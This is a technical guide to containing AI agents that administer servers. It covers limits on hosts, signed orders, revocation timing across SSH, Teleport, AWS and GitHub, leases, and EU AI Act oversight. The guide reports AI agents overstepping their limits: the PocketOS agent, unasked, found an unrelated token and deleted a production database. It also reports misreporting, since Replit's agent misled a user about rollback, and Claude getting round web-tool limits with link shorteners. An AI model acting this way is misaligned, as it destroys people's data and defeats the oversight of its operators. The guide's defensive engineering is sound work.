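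Splitting the control plane protects better against stolen authority than against a software flaw. The attackers of 2020 scanned the whole internet for Salt masters, so if the shop had run four unpatched masters exposed to the internet, they would probably have found all four that night. Firewalls would have kept the masters safe whether the shop ran one or four.

The shop should also spread each service across its groups of servers. If one group had all the web servers and another had all the databases, losing either would take the shop offline. With a quarter of both in each group, the shop might keep running after losing one, provided it had enough spare capacity and its databases kept copies of one another's data. Algolia lost more than 500 servers, but only 15 of its roughly 700 clusters stopped answering searches for more than five minutes, because in most clusters some servers stayed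 healthy and took over the work.

The drawback is that there are four control planes to patch, monitor and supply with credentials. Two may be more realistic for a company with 200 servers, with neither controlling the database backups.

### Limits on how many hosts an order may touch

An AI agent that repairs one full disk rarely needs to command 200 servers, so the shop could refuse any order that names more than five. It also needs to limit how many servers can receive a disruptive order within a certain time, because an intruder could otherwise reach all 200 by sending 40 orders of five in a few seconds.

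How tight that limit should be depends on how long people take to react. Ghost's engineers took six hours and 22 minutes from the first symptoms to find the cause. In that time, an intruder would have reached 195 of the shop's 200 servers at a limit of five every ten minutes, or 39 at a limit of one. BeyondTrust took three days from the first anomaly to revocation, which is longer than the roughly 33 hours an intruder would need to reach the whole fleet even at the tighter limit.

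A limit is therefore much more useful with an alarm. An AI agent doing ordinary repairs would rarely reach the limit, so an attempt to exceed it is a good reason to wake an engineer. The engineer would then look at the control plane from the first minutes instead of suspecting the network as the teams at Algolia and Ghost did.

Someone has to be able to lift the limit. When a flaw like Salt's appears on a Wednesday and attackers arrive on Sunday, a company with thousands of servers can't spend 33 hours updating the first 200. A second person's approval is a sensible requirement for lifting the limit to update the whole fleet quickly.

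Choosing where to enforce the limit is difficult. An intruder who takes over the control plane can switch off any limit enforced there. A single server can refuse to restart twice in an hour, but it can't detect that the other 199 received the same order. A fleet-wide limit needs a separate service that counts the orders and signs each one it permits, and the hosts have to refuse any order without its signature. The shop would run this service on a separate machine, under different accounts from the control plane. A failure of the service at 2:40 AM could also keep the AI agent from making a repair.

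### Checks on the host

Of these defences, only a check on the host still works after an attacker takes over the control plane. Xen Orchestra's example comes from package distribution rather than server management. Its company distributes software packages for XCP-ng, and customers' machines verify each package's signature. Xen Orchestra kept the signing key on a server that the Salt attack didn't reach, and reasoned that customers' machines would have rejected any packages the attackers altered. The attackers didn't try to alter any, so this wasn't tested.

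emisar's optional signatures apply the same principle to commands. Of the three incidents, this would have helped most against the Salt attack, in which outsiders sent text that no catalogue would have contained. It would have done less at the Treasury, because support staff need broad control of a user's screen and files, which a short list of actions can't easily describe. At Stryker, a catalogue alone would have let the wipe through. A required signature from a second person's key would have stopped it, unless the intruder had that key too.

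Anyone who can replace the program that performs the check can also remove the check. The shop probably already uses a tool like Salt, with root access to all 200 web servers, to install software and change settings. An outsider who took over that tool could replace emisar's runner, edit authorized_keys or add a new CA, however carefully the shop had restricted the AI agent. So the configuration tool needs at least as much protection as the agent's channel, starting with a firewall in front of its master.

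## The PocketOS deletion: an AI agent that went round the channel

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent found a credential in a file and used it to send a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, by a route that lacked the safeguards in Railway's other tools. Neither company reported an intruder or a planted instruction.

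PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident on X on Saturday 25 April, and Railway published its account the following Tuesday. Some later accounts get basic facts wrong. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, deleted the database and then looked for the backups. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab identifies the credential as a Railway token on the customer's own machine and describes one request that affected both the database and its backups.

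### The sequence

gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells Crane's post at length. Together with Railway's account, it gives this order of events for the afternoon of Friday 24 April:

1. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. A credential there didn't match.
2. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
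3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent the token to Railway's API with the instruction below. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the production database. Crane puts the whole deletion at nine seconds.

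When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, though this one is consistent with the task. The agent also quoted a rule it had been working under, which prohibited destructive commands. The rule named commands for git, a version control tool, but the agent had called Railway's API.

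### The token's reach, and the recovery

Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known that a token for managing domains could delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab contradicts part of this, since Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. Railway also offers outside applications OAuth with specific permissions. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

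A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped this deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the three token types restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows there, so Crane's complaint about operations is still valid.

On Saturday morning, rental offices had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on Sunday, and Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back. Accounts that say three months of data were permanently lost rely on Crane's first post.

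The recovery was quick but started two days late. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the request had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane evidently didn't know that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters.

Railway gave another customer a different answer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions from the dashboard, the website where people manage their services. PocketOS's recovery may therefore be partly due to a post that millions of people saw.

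Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API, as described in its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each token can access.

### Closing the other routes

Railway already had a guarded route for AI agents, an MCP server that offers a fixed list of tools, uses short-lived tokens and limits an agent to the projects the customer chooses. Abdelwahab writes that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can be true only if the agent has no other way in. PocketOS's agent called the older API directly and needed only the token from the file to do so.

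The shop could make the same mistake with a much stricter channel. Suppose its AI agent can use only declared actions on web-117, one of which prints configuration files, and a developer has left a cloud provider's token in one of those files. The agent also has a sandbox on the vendor's computers, where it can run code and reach the internet. It can read the token through the channel, then use it from the sandbox to ask the provider to delete the server's disk. The deletion request never reaches the runner on web-117, so the runner's argument checks don't apply.

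To make the channel the only route, the shop should first remove long-lived credentials from every file the agent can read, on the servers, in code repositories and on any machine where the agent's tools run. The web servers should also reject SSH keys that the shop's broker didn't certify, so that an old key in a forgotten directory no longer works. Smith repeats a story from Archit Lohokare, whose company AppViewX sells credential management, about an AI agent that was asked for a sample database. The agent found an SSH key, logged in to a remote server and copied real personal data. Lohokare doesn't name the company involved, so outsiders can't check the story.

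Any search for keys will miss some, so the provider's management interface is a better place for a firm limit, which would cover the missed keys too. The shop can remove the right to delete disks from every credential that programs use, and keep its backups in a separate account with separate logins. It can also have the provider refuse requests from unfamiliar addresses, as Algolia did with its central services after the Salt attack.

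Outbound traffic is harder to block. The shop can stop web-117 from contacting most of the internet, but the vendor's sandbox needs the same restriction, and the shop doesn't control it. Agents can also get around filters. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits on its web tool. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. The shop can't go that far if it uses Systems Manager, because its servers must reach AWS to receive work.

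A guarded channel is still useful, because AI agents also make many errors inside the route they are supposed to use. But a strict channel refuses more requests, and PocketOS's agent went looking for a token just after it hit an obstacle. The agents in Santos-Grueiro's tests usually took a permitted alternative, so refusal messages from the shop's channel should include one, such as paging the engineer on call.

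### Nine seconds

An engineer watching PocketOS's agent would have had to read the request, recognise the volume as production and stop the agent before it sent the request. Stopping the agent after Railway accepted the request would have changed nothing, because that single request deleted the volume. The wiping at Stryker went on for three hours, which left time to interrupt it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's files at that speed, and even then somebody at the keyboard might have saved half of them.

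Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an AI agent can't complete by itself, for instance by text message or email. This would probably have saved the database if the message had read "production database, in use". If the message had shown only a volume number and the agent's reason, an engineer might have approved the deletion, because the agent apparently mistook the volume for a staging one. The provider should therefore supply the description from its own records. The approval must also cover only that exact request, and somebody has to be available to give it.

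Delayed deletion protects data even if nobody is awake when the delete request arrives. The provider takes the volume out of service but keeps its contents for a fixed time, during which the customer can restore them. PocketOS would still have had an outage on Friday, but it could have restored the data itself without reaching Railway's chief executive.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A company would notice a dead reservation system within minutes, but it might not open an archive of old invoices for months. The credential that deletes the data also must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin. People shouldn't rely on the AI agent to tell them what they can recover. After an agent at the coding service Replit deleted a database in 2025, it at first told the user, Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that this appeared to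 be misleading.

A pending deletion can also confuse the user. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon repeatedly deleted volumes that still appeared in the list, then reported a fault to Railway. Railway explained that the deletions had worked and the volumes were in their 48-hour pending period. An AI agent could misread the list in the same way and try something more drastic, so the reply to a deletion request should include the deletion's pending status and when it becomes final.

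On web-117, delayed deletion would leave the disk full if `clear_old_logs` moved the debug log to a bin on the same disk. The action would have to copy the log to other storage before deleting it, which could take several minutes while customers see errors. Nobody needs the debug log, so immediate deletion is better. The shop should use delayed deletion only for databases, disk images and backups.

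### A database wiped through permitted access

Three months after the PocketOS deletion, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, relies on that post, so the case is much less well supported than the PocketOS deletion, where the customer and provider agree on the main events.

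According to the post, the developer had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma uses a scratch database for the comparison and empties it first, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the old files it used to rebuild the structure didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources.

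Here the agent used access that the developer had deliberately given it, so closing other routes would have made no difference. Requiring approval might not have helped, because a command named `diff` looks read-only. Railway's 48-hour delay would not have helped, because the volume stayed where it was and only its contents changed. A database login without permission to alter tables would have stopped the command. A recent backup that the agent couldn't reach would have limited the loss.

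Stories like this one need checking before anyone draws lessons from them. In October 2026 a newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and no AI involvement (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

### Whether this was ordinary carelessness with a key

Some engineers see nothing new in the PocketOS case. One reply in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum) says customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. Much of this is right, since a thief or a faulty script with the same token could have deleted the same volume, and the remedies, narrow tokens and separate backups, are older than AI agents.

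PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes a reply to the charge that PocketOS was to blame. The reply compares the company to a driver who paid for airbags that didn't exist. The comparison is only partly fair to Railway, which had disclosed in its documentation that the deletion was permanent and what would happen to the backups. But Railway admits that its set-up process led customers towards the broadest token.

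The reply doesn't cover the agent's search for another credential. When an ordinary script's credential fails, the script stops with an error. It doesn't search unrelated files for another one and work out how to use it. A forgotten key used to be dangerous mainly if a thief found it, but now it is also dangerous if an AI agent doing legitimate work can read it.

Newer models may do this less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports destructive behaviour at a rate of 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. Those tests supplied the start of the model's response, so the rates don't predict how often models do this in ordinary work. Even so, the shop should treat every credential its AI agent can read as one it has given the agent. If a file on web-117 contains a token that can delete the customer database, the agent can delete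 the database, even if its list of declared actions doesn't include that.

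## Cutting an AI agent off: what each design stops, and how fast

The request that deleted PocketOS's database finished too quickly for anyone to interrupt it. Many mistakes take longer, because the AI agent sends dozens of commands or starts one that runs for several minutes. Someone who notices in time can then save most of the data.

Suppose the engineer on call checks web-117 at 2:47 AM and sees the agent deleting product images, which it has mistaken for old log archives. The engineer has to stop five things:

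- New connections: the agent can log in to web-117 again, or to any of the other 199 servers.
- Live sessions: a session that is already open accepts more commands.
- Running commands: a deletion that has started continues without further instructions.
- Queued work: a restart may be waiting in a job queue.
- Leftovers: the agent may have started a background process, scheduled a task for 3:00 AM or added an SSH key.

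A button labelled "revoke" often stops only new connections.

### How many commands run after the decision

The number of commands an agent can still run after someone decides to stop it equals its command rate multiplied by the delay before the stop takes effect. If the agent sends one command every two seconds, a 30-second delay allows 15 more commands, and a session that outlives the revocation by an hour allows 1,800. These figures are illustrative, as are the later ones that use the same rate.

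Real rates vary widely. A language model may need several seconds to choose each command, while a script it has written can run hundreds in a second. The harm also depends on what the commands do, since 14 of the 15 might only list files and the other might delete every image.

Part of the delay comes from the engineer, who has to work out which control applies, log in with a second factor and type the right command. The shop can shorten this by putting the exact commands in the alert. An earlier alarm may help more, because at the same rate the agent had already sent 210 commands between 2:40 and 2:47.

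### SSH keys and certificates

On a bastion, the obvious step is to remove the AI agent's key. OpenSSH checks the key at login, so this stops new connections and leaves open sessions alone. Stopping the SSH server may not help, because many Linux systems deliberately keep existing sessions open when it stops, so that administrators don't cut themselves off. On a typical system that uses systemd, the program that starts and stops services, an engineer with root access can do better with two commands:

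```
sudo usermod --expiredate 1 ai     # refuse new logins
sudo loginctl terminate-user ai    # end open sessions and what they started
```

On the bastion, one command blocks new logins by the agent, and a second ends its open sessions. They run in that order because software on the vendor's side may reconnect as soon as a session drops. Together, they cut the agent's connections to all 200 web servers at once.

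It doesn't reliably stop the deletion on web-117. AI agents often run commands without a terminal, and Linux doesn't signal those commands when the connection closes. `rm` normally prints nothing, so it may never get an error from writing to the closed connection and will run to the end. The engineer therefore has to run the same two commands on web-117. Those commands don't stop work that the agent has handed to another service, such as a scheduled task.

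Certificates from a broker have the same gap, because Miller's draft standard has no rule for closing a session when its certificate expires. If the agent logs in at 2:49 with a certificate that expires at 2:50, the session could still be open at 3:50, the case that allows 1,800 commands.

Other encrypted connections behave similarly. One contributor to *Existing connections on certification expires*, a discussion among users of the encryption library OpenSSL, explains that the library doesn't end an open connection when a certificate expires. Cloudflare, which also sells controlled access to servers, says it does not control how long an active SSH session lasts.

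A list of blocked certificates takes time to reach every host, as Linux Identity warns. If the web servers fetched the list every 15 minutes, it would often arrive after a 10-minute certificate had expired. The list is more useful for credentials that last for days.

### Teleport's locks

Teleport has a control that covers live sessions as well as new ones. In Teleport's *Session and Identity Locking*, a lock is a central record that names a target, such as a user, a role, a server or an approved access request. While the lock is in force, Teleport rejects new requests from the target and terminates its active connections. The engineer could stop the shop's AI agent with one command:

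```
tctl lock --user bot-shop-ai --message "Stopped by on-call, incident 5512"
```

This locks every copy of the bot that shares the account. Teleport can also lock a single copy. A lock on the Linux account `root` would shut out the shop's engineers too, and a lock on web-117 would cut them off from the server they need to repair.

Only someone whose role allows them to create locks can do this, so the shop should check beforehand that whoever is on call has that permission. The engineer should also leave off the optional time limit, so that the lock lasts until somebody removes it. With a ten-hour limit, the agent could log in again at 12:47 PM even if nobody had found the cause.

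Each Teleport service receives locks through a subscription to events from the Auth Service. A server that loses contact stops receiving new locks. In the default "best effort" mode, it keeps using the last locks it received, so an agent with an open session might keep working. In "strict" mode, Teleport ends all interactions when the lock data may be out of date.

The shop doesn't have to choose one mode for everyone. A role can be strict while the rest of the system is not, and if any role involved in a session is strict, that setting wins. A role for the AI agent could include these options:

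```
options:
  max_session_ttl: 10m
  disconnect_expired_cert: true
  lock: strict
```

The second option ends a live session when its certificate expires, which plain SSH does not do. The example role in Teleport's reference sets this option to false. With both the ten-minute limit and this option on, a forgotten session lasts at most ten minutes, long enough for 300 commands.

An idle timeout is a weaker safeguard. Teleport detects idle SSH sessions from network traffic, so an agent that deletes files every two seconds never triggers the timeout. For a risky repair, Teleport can require a moderator to be present, and by default it ends the session if the moderator leaves. But this rule would also keep the agent out of web-117 at 2:40 AM until a moderator joined.

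Teleport's *Revoking Access* explains that Teleport issues too many short-lived certificates to support traditional revocation. The alternative to a lock is to replace the certificate authority, which is proportionate to a stolen signing key but far too slow and disruptive for one misbehaving agent.

### Commands and sessions in Systems Manager

AWS's service needs at least two acts, because stopping what the AI agent has started doesn't prevent it from sending more. An administrator should first add a rule to the agent's IAM role that refuses every Systems Manager operation:

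```
{"Effect": "Deny", "Action": "ssm:*", "Resource": "*"}
```

A refusal in IAM overrides any permission, though the change can take some seconds to spread through AWS.

An administrator can terminate an agent's open interactive shell session. According to AWS's *TerminateSession*, this closes the data connection to the connector on the server, and nobody can resume the session. AWS's *End a session* gives an idle limit of 20 minutes, which a busy agent wouldn't reach.

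A command sent with SendCommand is harder to stop. AWS's *cancel_command* describes cancellation as an attempt that may not end the underlying process. AWS's *Canceling a command* adds that the attempt is possible only while the command is pending or executing. If the agent has sent a deletion to the whole fleet, cancelling is still worthwhile, because AWS by default delivers a command to 50 servers at a time and may not have reached the rest. An engineer may have to log in to the servers where the deletion is already running and kill it.

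The agent may also have scheduled work in AWS itself. Systems Manager can run a document on a schedule, and a schedule the agent created would keep running after the agent lost its permissions. The shop should therefore not let the agent create schedules.

### Tunnels and workers

The emergency procedure for Anthropic's tunnel starts on the customer's machines:

1. Stop the two tunnel programs.
2. Remove the MCP servers from any Claude sessions that use them.
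3. Archive the tunnel, which invalidates its token and detaches its domain.
4. Report the suspected break-in to Anthropic.
5. Set up a new tunnel, and replace the OAuth tokens that the affected servers issued.
6. Read the logs before putting the new tunnel into service.

For customers who use Docker, the first step is to run `docker compose down --timeout 0`. The routine shutdown omits `--timeout 0`, so Docker normally gives each program ten seconds to finish. At one request every two seconds, that would let through five more requests.

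Stopping the tunnel prevents new requests from arriving by that route, but it doesn't cancel a request that the shop's MCP server has already accepted. If `clear_old_logs` is deleting files on web-117, the server may finish the job even though it can no longer return the result. To stop the deletion, the shop would need to build a cancel function into the server or kill the process on web-117. The same limit applies when OpenAI's customers stop `tunnel-client`.

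The shop can cut off a Claude worker centrally by revoking its environment key. Anthropic checks the key on every request, so revocation takes effect on the worker's next call. The worker calls Anthropic to return each result and to send heartbeats, so the agent should lose the ability to issue commands almost at once. Revoking the key doesn't kill a command already running on the shop's machine. If a worker uses a secret issued for a single session instead of the environment key, the shop should test whether revoking the key stops that session too.

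Unclaimed sessions stay in Anthropic's queue, so the shop should empty it before starting a new worker with a new key. Otherwise that worker could claim the session that caused the trouble.

Some workers can also delay their own shutdown. The Claude Code worker normally starts winding down its sessions at the first stop signal, but Anthropic lets customers keep those sessions running for a set number of minutes so that a software update doesn't interrupt people's work. If the shop had set this delay to 30 minutes, an engineer who relied on the ordinary stop signal at 2:47 AM would allow 900 more commands. In an emergency, the engineer should force the process to end immediately.

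A worker that polls only occasionally is slower to cut off. In AutomationAI, an automation product from CloudRadial, a revocation reaches the runner when it next polls for work. If the runner polls every minute, that could take up to a minute, and a job it had already fetched would still run. Once the revocation arrives, the runner records locally that it has been retired and makes no further calls, even after a restart.

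### Cancelling a GitHub job

GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference* describes what happens after an engineer cancels a run:

1. GitHub checks each running job's conditions again. A job with the condition `always()` keeps running.
2. GitHub tells the runners to cancel the other jobs.
3. The runner sends the current step's main process an interrupt, like pressing Ctrl-C, and waits 7.5 seconds.
4. If the process hasn't ended, the runner sends a termination signal and waits another 2.5 seconds.
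5. The runner then kills the process and those it started.

A script that ignores the first two cancellation signals can continue for ten seconds, or five commands. GitHub forcibly ends any cancelled jobs and steps that are still running after five minutes. If an AI agent writes its own workflow, a reviewer should look for `always()`, a condition that lets a step run despite cancellation. The agent could include it for an innocent reason, such as a final clean-up step. GitHub has a separate force-cancel request that bypasses such conditions.

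Linux permissions may cause a longer delay. The shop's example workflow runs under an ordinary account and uses sudo to run the clean-up program as root. Linux doesn't let an ordinary account kill a root process, so the runner may be unable to stop the deletion. The clean-up program should have its own time limit, and an engineer with root access should know how to find it. GitHub can reach processes on web-117 only through the runner, so if the runner has hung or lost its connection, the cancellation has no effect there until the runner recovers.

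A GitOps controller keeps applying an approved change even after the AI agent has lost all access. An engineer has to pause the controller or restore the earlier version in the repository.

### Declared actions

emisar's packs set a time limit for every action, and the runner on the host enforces it. The shop's restart can't run for more than 60 seconds even if nobody is watching. To stop new actions, an administrator can change the central policy to deny them, or stop the runner on one host.

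Declared actions also limit what an agent can leave on a server after it is cut off. An agent with a root shell can schedule a task or add an SSH key in one line, but an agent that can only restart `shop-web` and clear a fixed directory can do neither. This advantage disappears if the catalogue includes an action that writes to any file the agent names.

### When the control plane is down or hostile

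An engineer may discover the problem while the control plane is unreachable, perhaps because the same network fault has affected both. An intruder may also have taken it over, as at Salt's users and at Stryker. The intruder could then remove a lock, lift a refusal or issue a new key, so the shop needs a stop that works on its own side:

| Design | Stop through the control plane | Stop without it |
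|---|---|---|
| Bastion | None needed | Root on the bastion and the web servers ends the account's sessions |
| Vault | An administrator refuses new certificates | As with a bastion |
| Teleport | Anyone with permission creates a lock | Root on each server stops the connector and kills its sessions |
| Systems Manager | An AWS administrator denies, terminates and cancels | Root on each server stops the connector and kills its commands |
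| Anthropic's tunnel | An administrator archives the tunnel | Whoever runs the tunnel programs stops them |
| Claude worker | An administrator revokes the environment key | Whoever runs the worker kills it and its commands |
| GitHub runner | Someone with write access cancels the run | Root on the server stops the runner and kills its job |
| emisar | An administrator denies the actions | Root on each server stops the runner or, with signed requests, removes the bridge's key |

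An engineer can quickly stop a connector on one server, but stopping it on 200 requires a tool that can reach them all without depending on the channel the engineer is trying to close.

A single firewall change can cut the agent off. With Anthropic's tunnel, the shop can block outbound connections on port 7844 from the machine that runs cloudflared. With connectors on the web servers, it can block the control plane's addresses for the whole fleet. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the engineer also has to clear existing ones, or the connector will keep using the one it already has open.

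The block can also stop useful work. Web servers that can't reach AWS may lose access to their storage as well as to Systems Manager, and blocking GitHub would stop the shop's developers from releasing a fix. Anthropic used a broad cut-off of this kind in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A narrower rule that blocks only the addresses the agent's channel needs is worth preparing in advance, so that nobody has to work out the list during an incident.

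The vendor's own stop button is also useful because it prevents the model from choosing another action, whatever route the agent was using, including a forgotten key or a token in a file. But it depends entirely on the vendor, and commands already running on the shop's servers continue.

### Permission that lapses unless somebody renews it

All these stops require a message to arrive somewhere. An alternative is a permission that expires unless renewed, often called a lease. The host accepts the AI agent's commands only while the shop keeps renewing the lease, so the shop stops the agent by not renewing it. An intruder who blocks the shop's messages to web-117 therefore ends the agent's access instead of preserving it.

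The delay depends on the length of the lease. If a service renews the agent's 60-second lease every 30 seconds, the agent loses access 30 to 60 seconds after the shop decides to stop renewing, depending on how recent the last renewal was. In that time it can run 15 to 30 commands. Renewing a ten-second lease every five seconds reduces that to between two and five. But any network interruption longer than ten seconds would then cut off a legitimate repair, perhaps after the agent had stopped the web service and before it had restarted it.

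A short-lived SSH certificate only limits how long an agent can start new logins. Teleport has an option to disconnect live sessions too when the certificate expires. To stop commands that are already running, a small program on the host must end them when the permission lapses. Metere's system for supercomputers pauses the job instead, which does less damage if the interruption is brief, because the job can resume where it stopped.

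The control plane shouldn't be able to renew the permission by itself, since an intruder there would keep renewing it. The shop can sign renewals on a separate machine and put the matching public key on the web servers to verify them. The agent also must not have unrestricted root access, because it could then turn off the program that enforces the lease or set the server's clock back.

Operators also have to decide whether a person or a machine renews the lease. If an engineer has to renew it every 15 minutes, the agent can't run unattended overnight. If renewal is automatic, the agent keeps its access until a person or an alarm intervenes, so the lease protects against lost contact but doesn't replace monitoring.

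### The price of failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses access when it can't check permission, and fails open if it allows access anyway. Leases and Teleport's strict mode fail closed, so an outage of the central service locks the AI agent out.

If the service that renews permission works 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year. The lock-out would affect about one repair in 1,000 if those hours were unrelated to the shop's own faults, but they are often related. A network failure that fills web-117's log with error messages may also cut web-117 off from the renewal service, and the agent would lose access just when the shop needed a repair.

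Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours on 4 October 2021. Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, explained the cause in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to assess the capacity of the network between Facebook's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. A program that checks such commands should have blocked it but had a bug.

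A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, were designed to withdraw from the internet when they couldn't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one server has a bad connection, because others can take over. That day, all of them lost contact and withdrew at once, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook even though the DNS servers were still running.

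The engineers couldn't connect to the data centres by their normal route or by the separate emergency one, and the loss of DNS broke many of their internal tools. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which were hard to enter and held equipment designed to be difficult to change even with physical access. This security delayed the repair further, but Janardhan thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

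The shop could lock itself out in a similar way, though no AI agent was involved in that case. If it set Teleport to strict mode for everyone, losing the Auth Service would end the engineers' sessions on all 200 web servers along with the agent's, and the engineers would need Teleport to be working before they could repair it.

It makes more sense to fail closed for the AI agent and keep another way in for people. The engineers could have an emergency account that works through the hosting provider's console and doesn't depend on the broker, the shop's DNS or its usual login service. The danger, as PocketOS shows, is that an agent that finds the account's credential can use it too. The shop should keep the credential on a physical security key or in a safe, raise an alarm at every use, and test the account a few times a year.

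Some teams may still prefer to let the agent fail open for low-risk work. An agent that only reads disk usage does little harm if a revocation reaches it five minutes late, and its readings may be useful during an outage. With the same delay, an agent that can delete files could run 150 commands.

### Leftovers and half-finished repairs

After cutting the connections and killing the commands, the engineer has to find out what the AI agent changed. This includes checking web-117 for unfamiliar processes, scheduled tasks, accounts, sudo rules and SSH keys. The engineer also has to check the connectors, because a planted instruction could have led the agent to register the AWS connector to an attacker's account or install another GitHub runner. Either would keep working no matter what the shop shut off in its own control plane.

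A web server is usually easier to replace than to inspect. The shop can save a copy of the disk for investigators, then rebuild web-117 from a stored image, which removes anything the agent left on that machine. Rebuilding doesn't undo what the agent did elsewhere, such as creating a token at the hosting provider or merging a change into the code repository. The shop's databases need inspection too, since rebuilding them from an image would lose recent orders.

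Claude can also leave notes behind. Managed Agents can give a session a memory store, a set of files that carries information between sessions. According to Anthropic, a worker normally deletes its local copy when the session ends, but one that exits without cleaning up leaves the copy on the machine. Killing the worker in an emergency may therefore leave customer data there. The main copy stays with Anthropic, and if it contains a note that `/srv/images` holds old logs, the next session may make the same mistake. Anthropic keeps the version history, so an engineer can check when the note appeared.

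Cutting an agent off mid-task can leave a server in a bad state. If the agent has shut down the web service on web-117 to release a deleted log file, and the engineer cuts the agent off before it restarts the service, web-117 stays offline. Losing one server out of 200 is tolerable, but a half-finished change to a database's structure could stop the whole shop, and the engineer would have to decide whether to complete or reverse it.

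The shop can design its actions to tolerate losing the agent partway through. `shop.restart_web` has systemd stop and start the service as one operation, so a cutoff halfway through doesn't matter. A clean-up program that deletes one file at a time can stop safely after any file. Programs that make longer changes should record each completed step on the server, so that an engineer who takes over can tell where the agent stopped.

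### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 makes a similar requirement law for high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

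The Act classifies a system as high-risk by its purpose. High-risk uses include choosing between job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, and serving as a safety component in electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. An AI agent that clears disks for an online shop is probably not high-risk, but one that acts as a safety component in a large data centre could be. Its provider would then have to comply even if based outside the EU.

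The original Act applied these duties to most listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly the system must halt, or whether the stop must work when the provider's control plane is down. The shop can measure both with a harmless test. An engineer has the agent write the time to a file on a test server every two seconds, both directly and from a background script, then notes the time when deciding to stop the agent and uses the stop. Each line written after that time represents a command that would still have run. The engineer can repeat the test with the control plane blocked at the firewall, and check the file the next morning for lines the background script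 added overnight.
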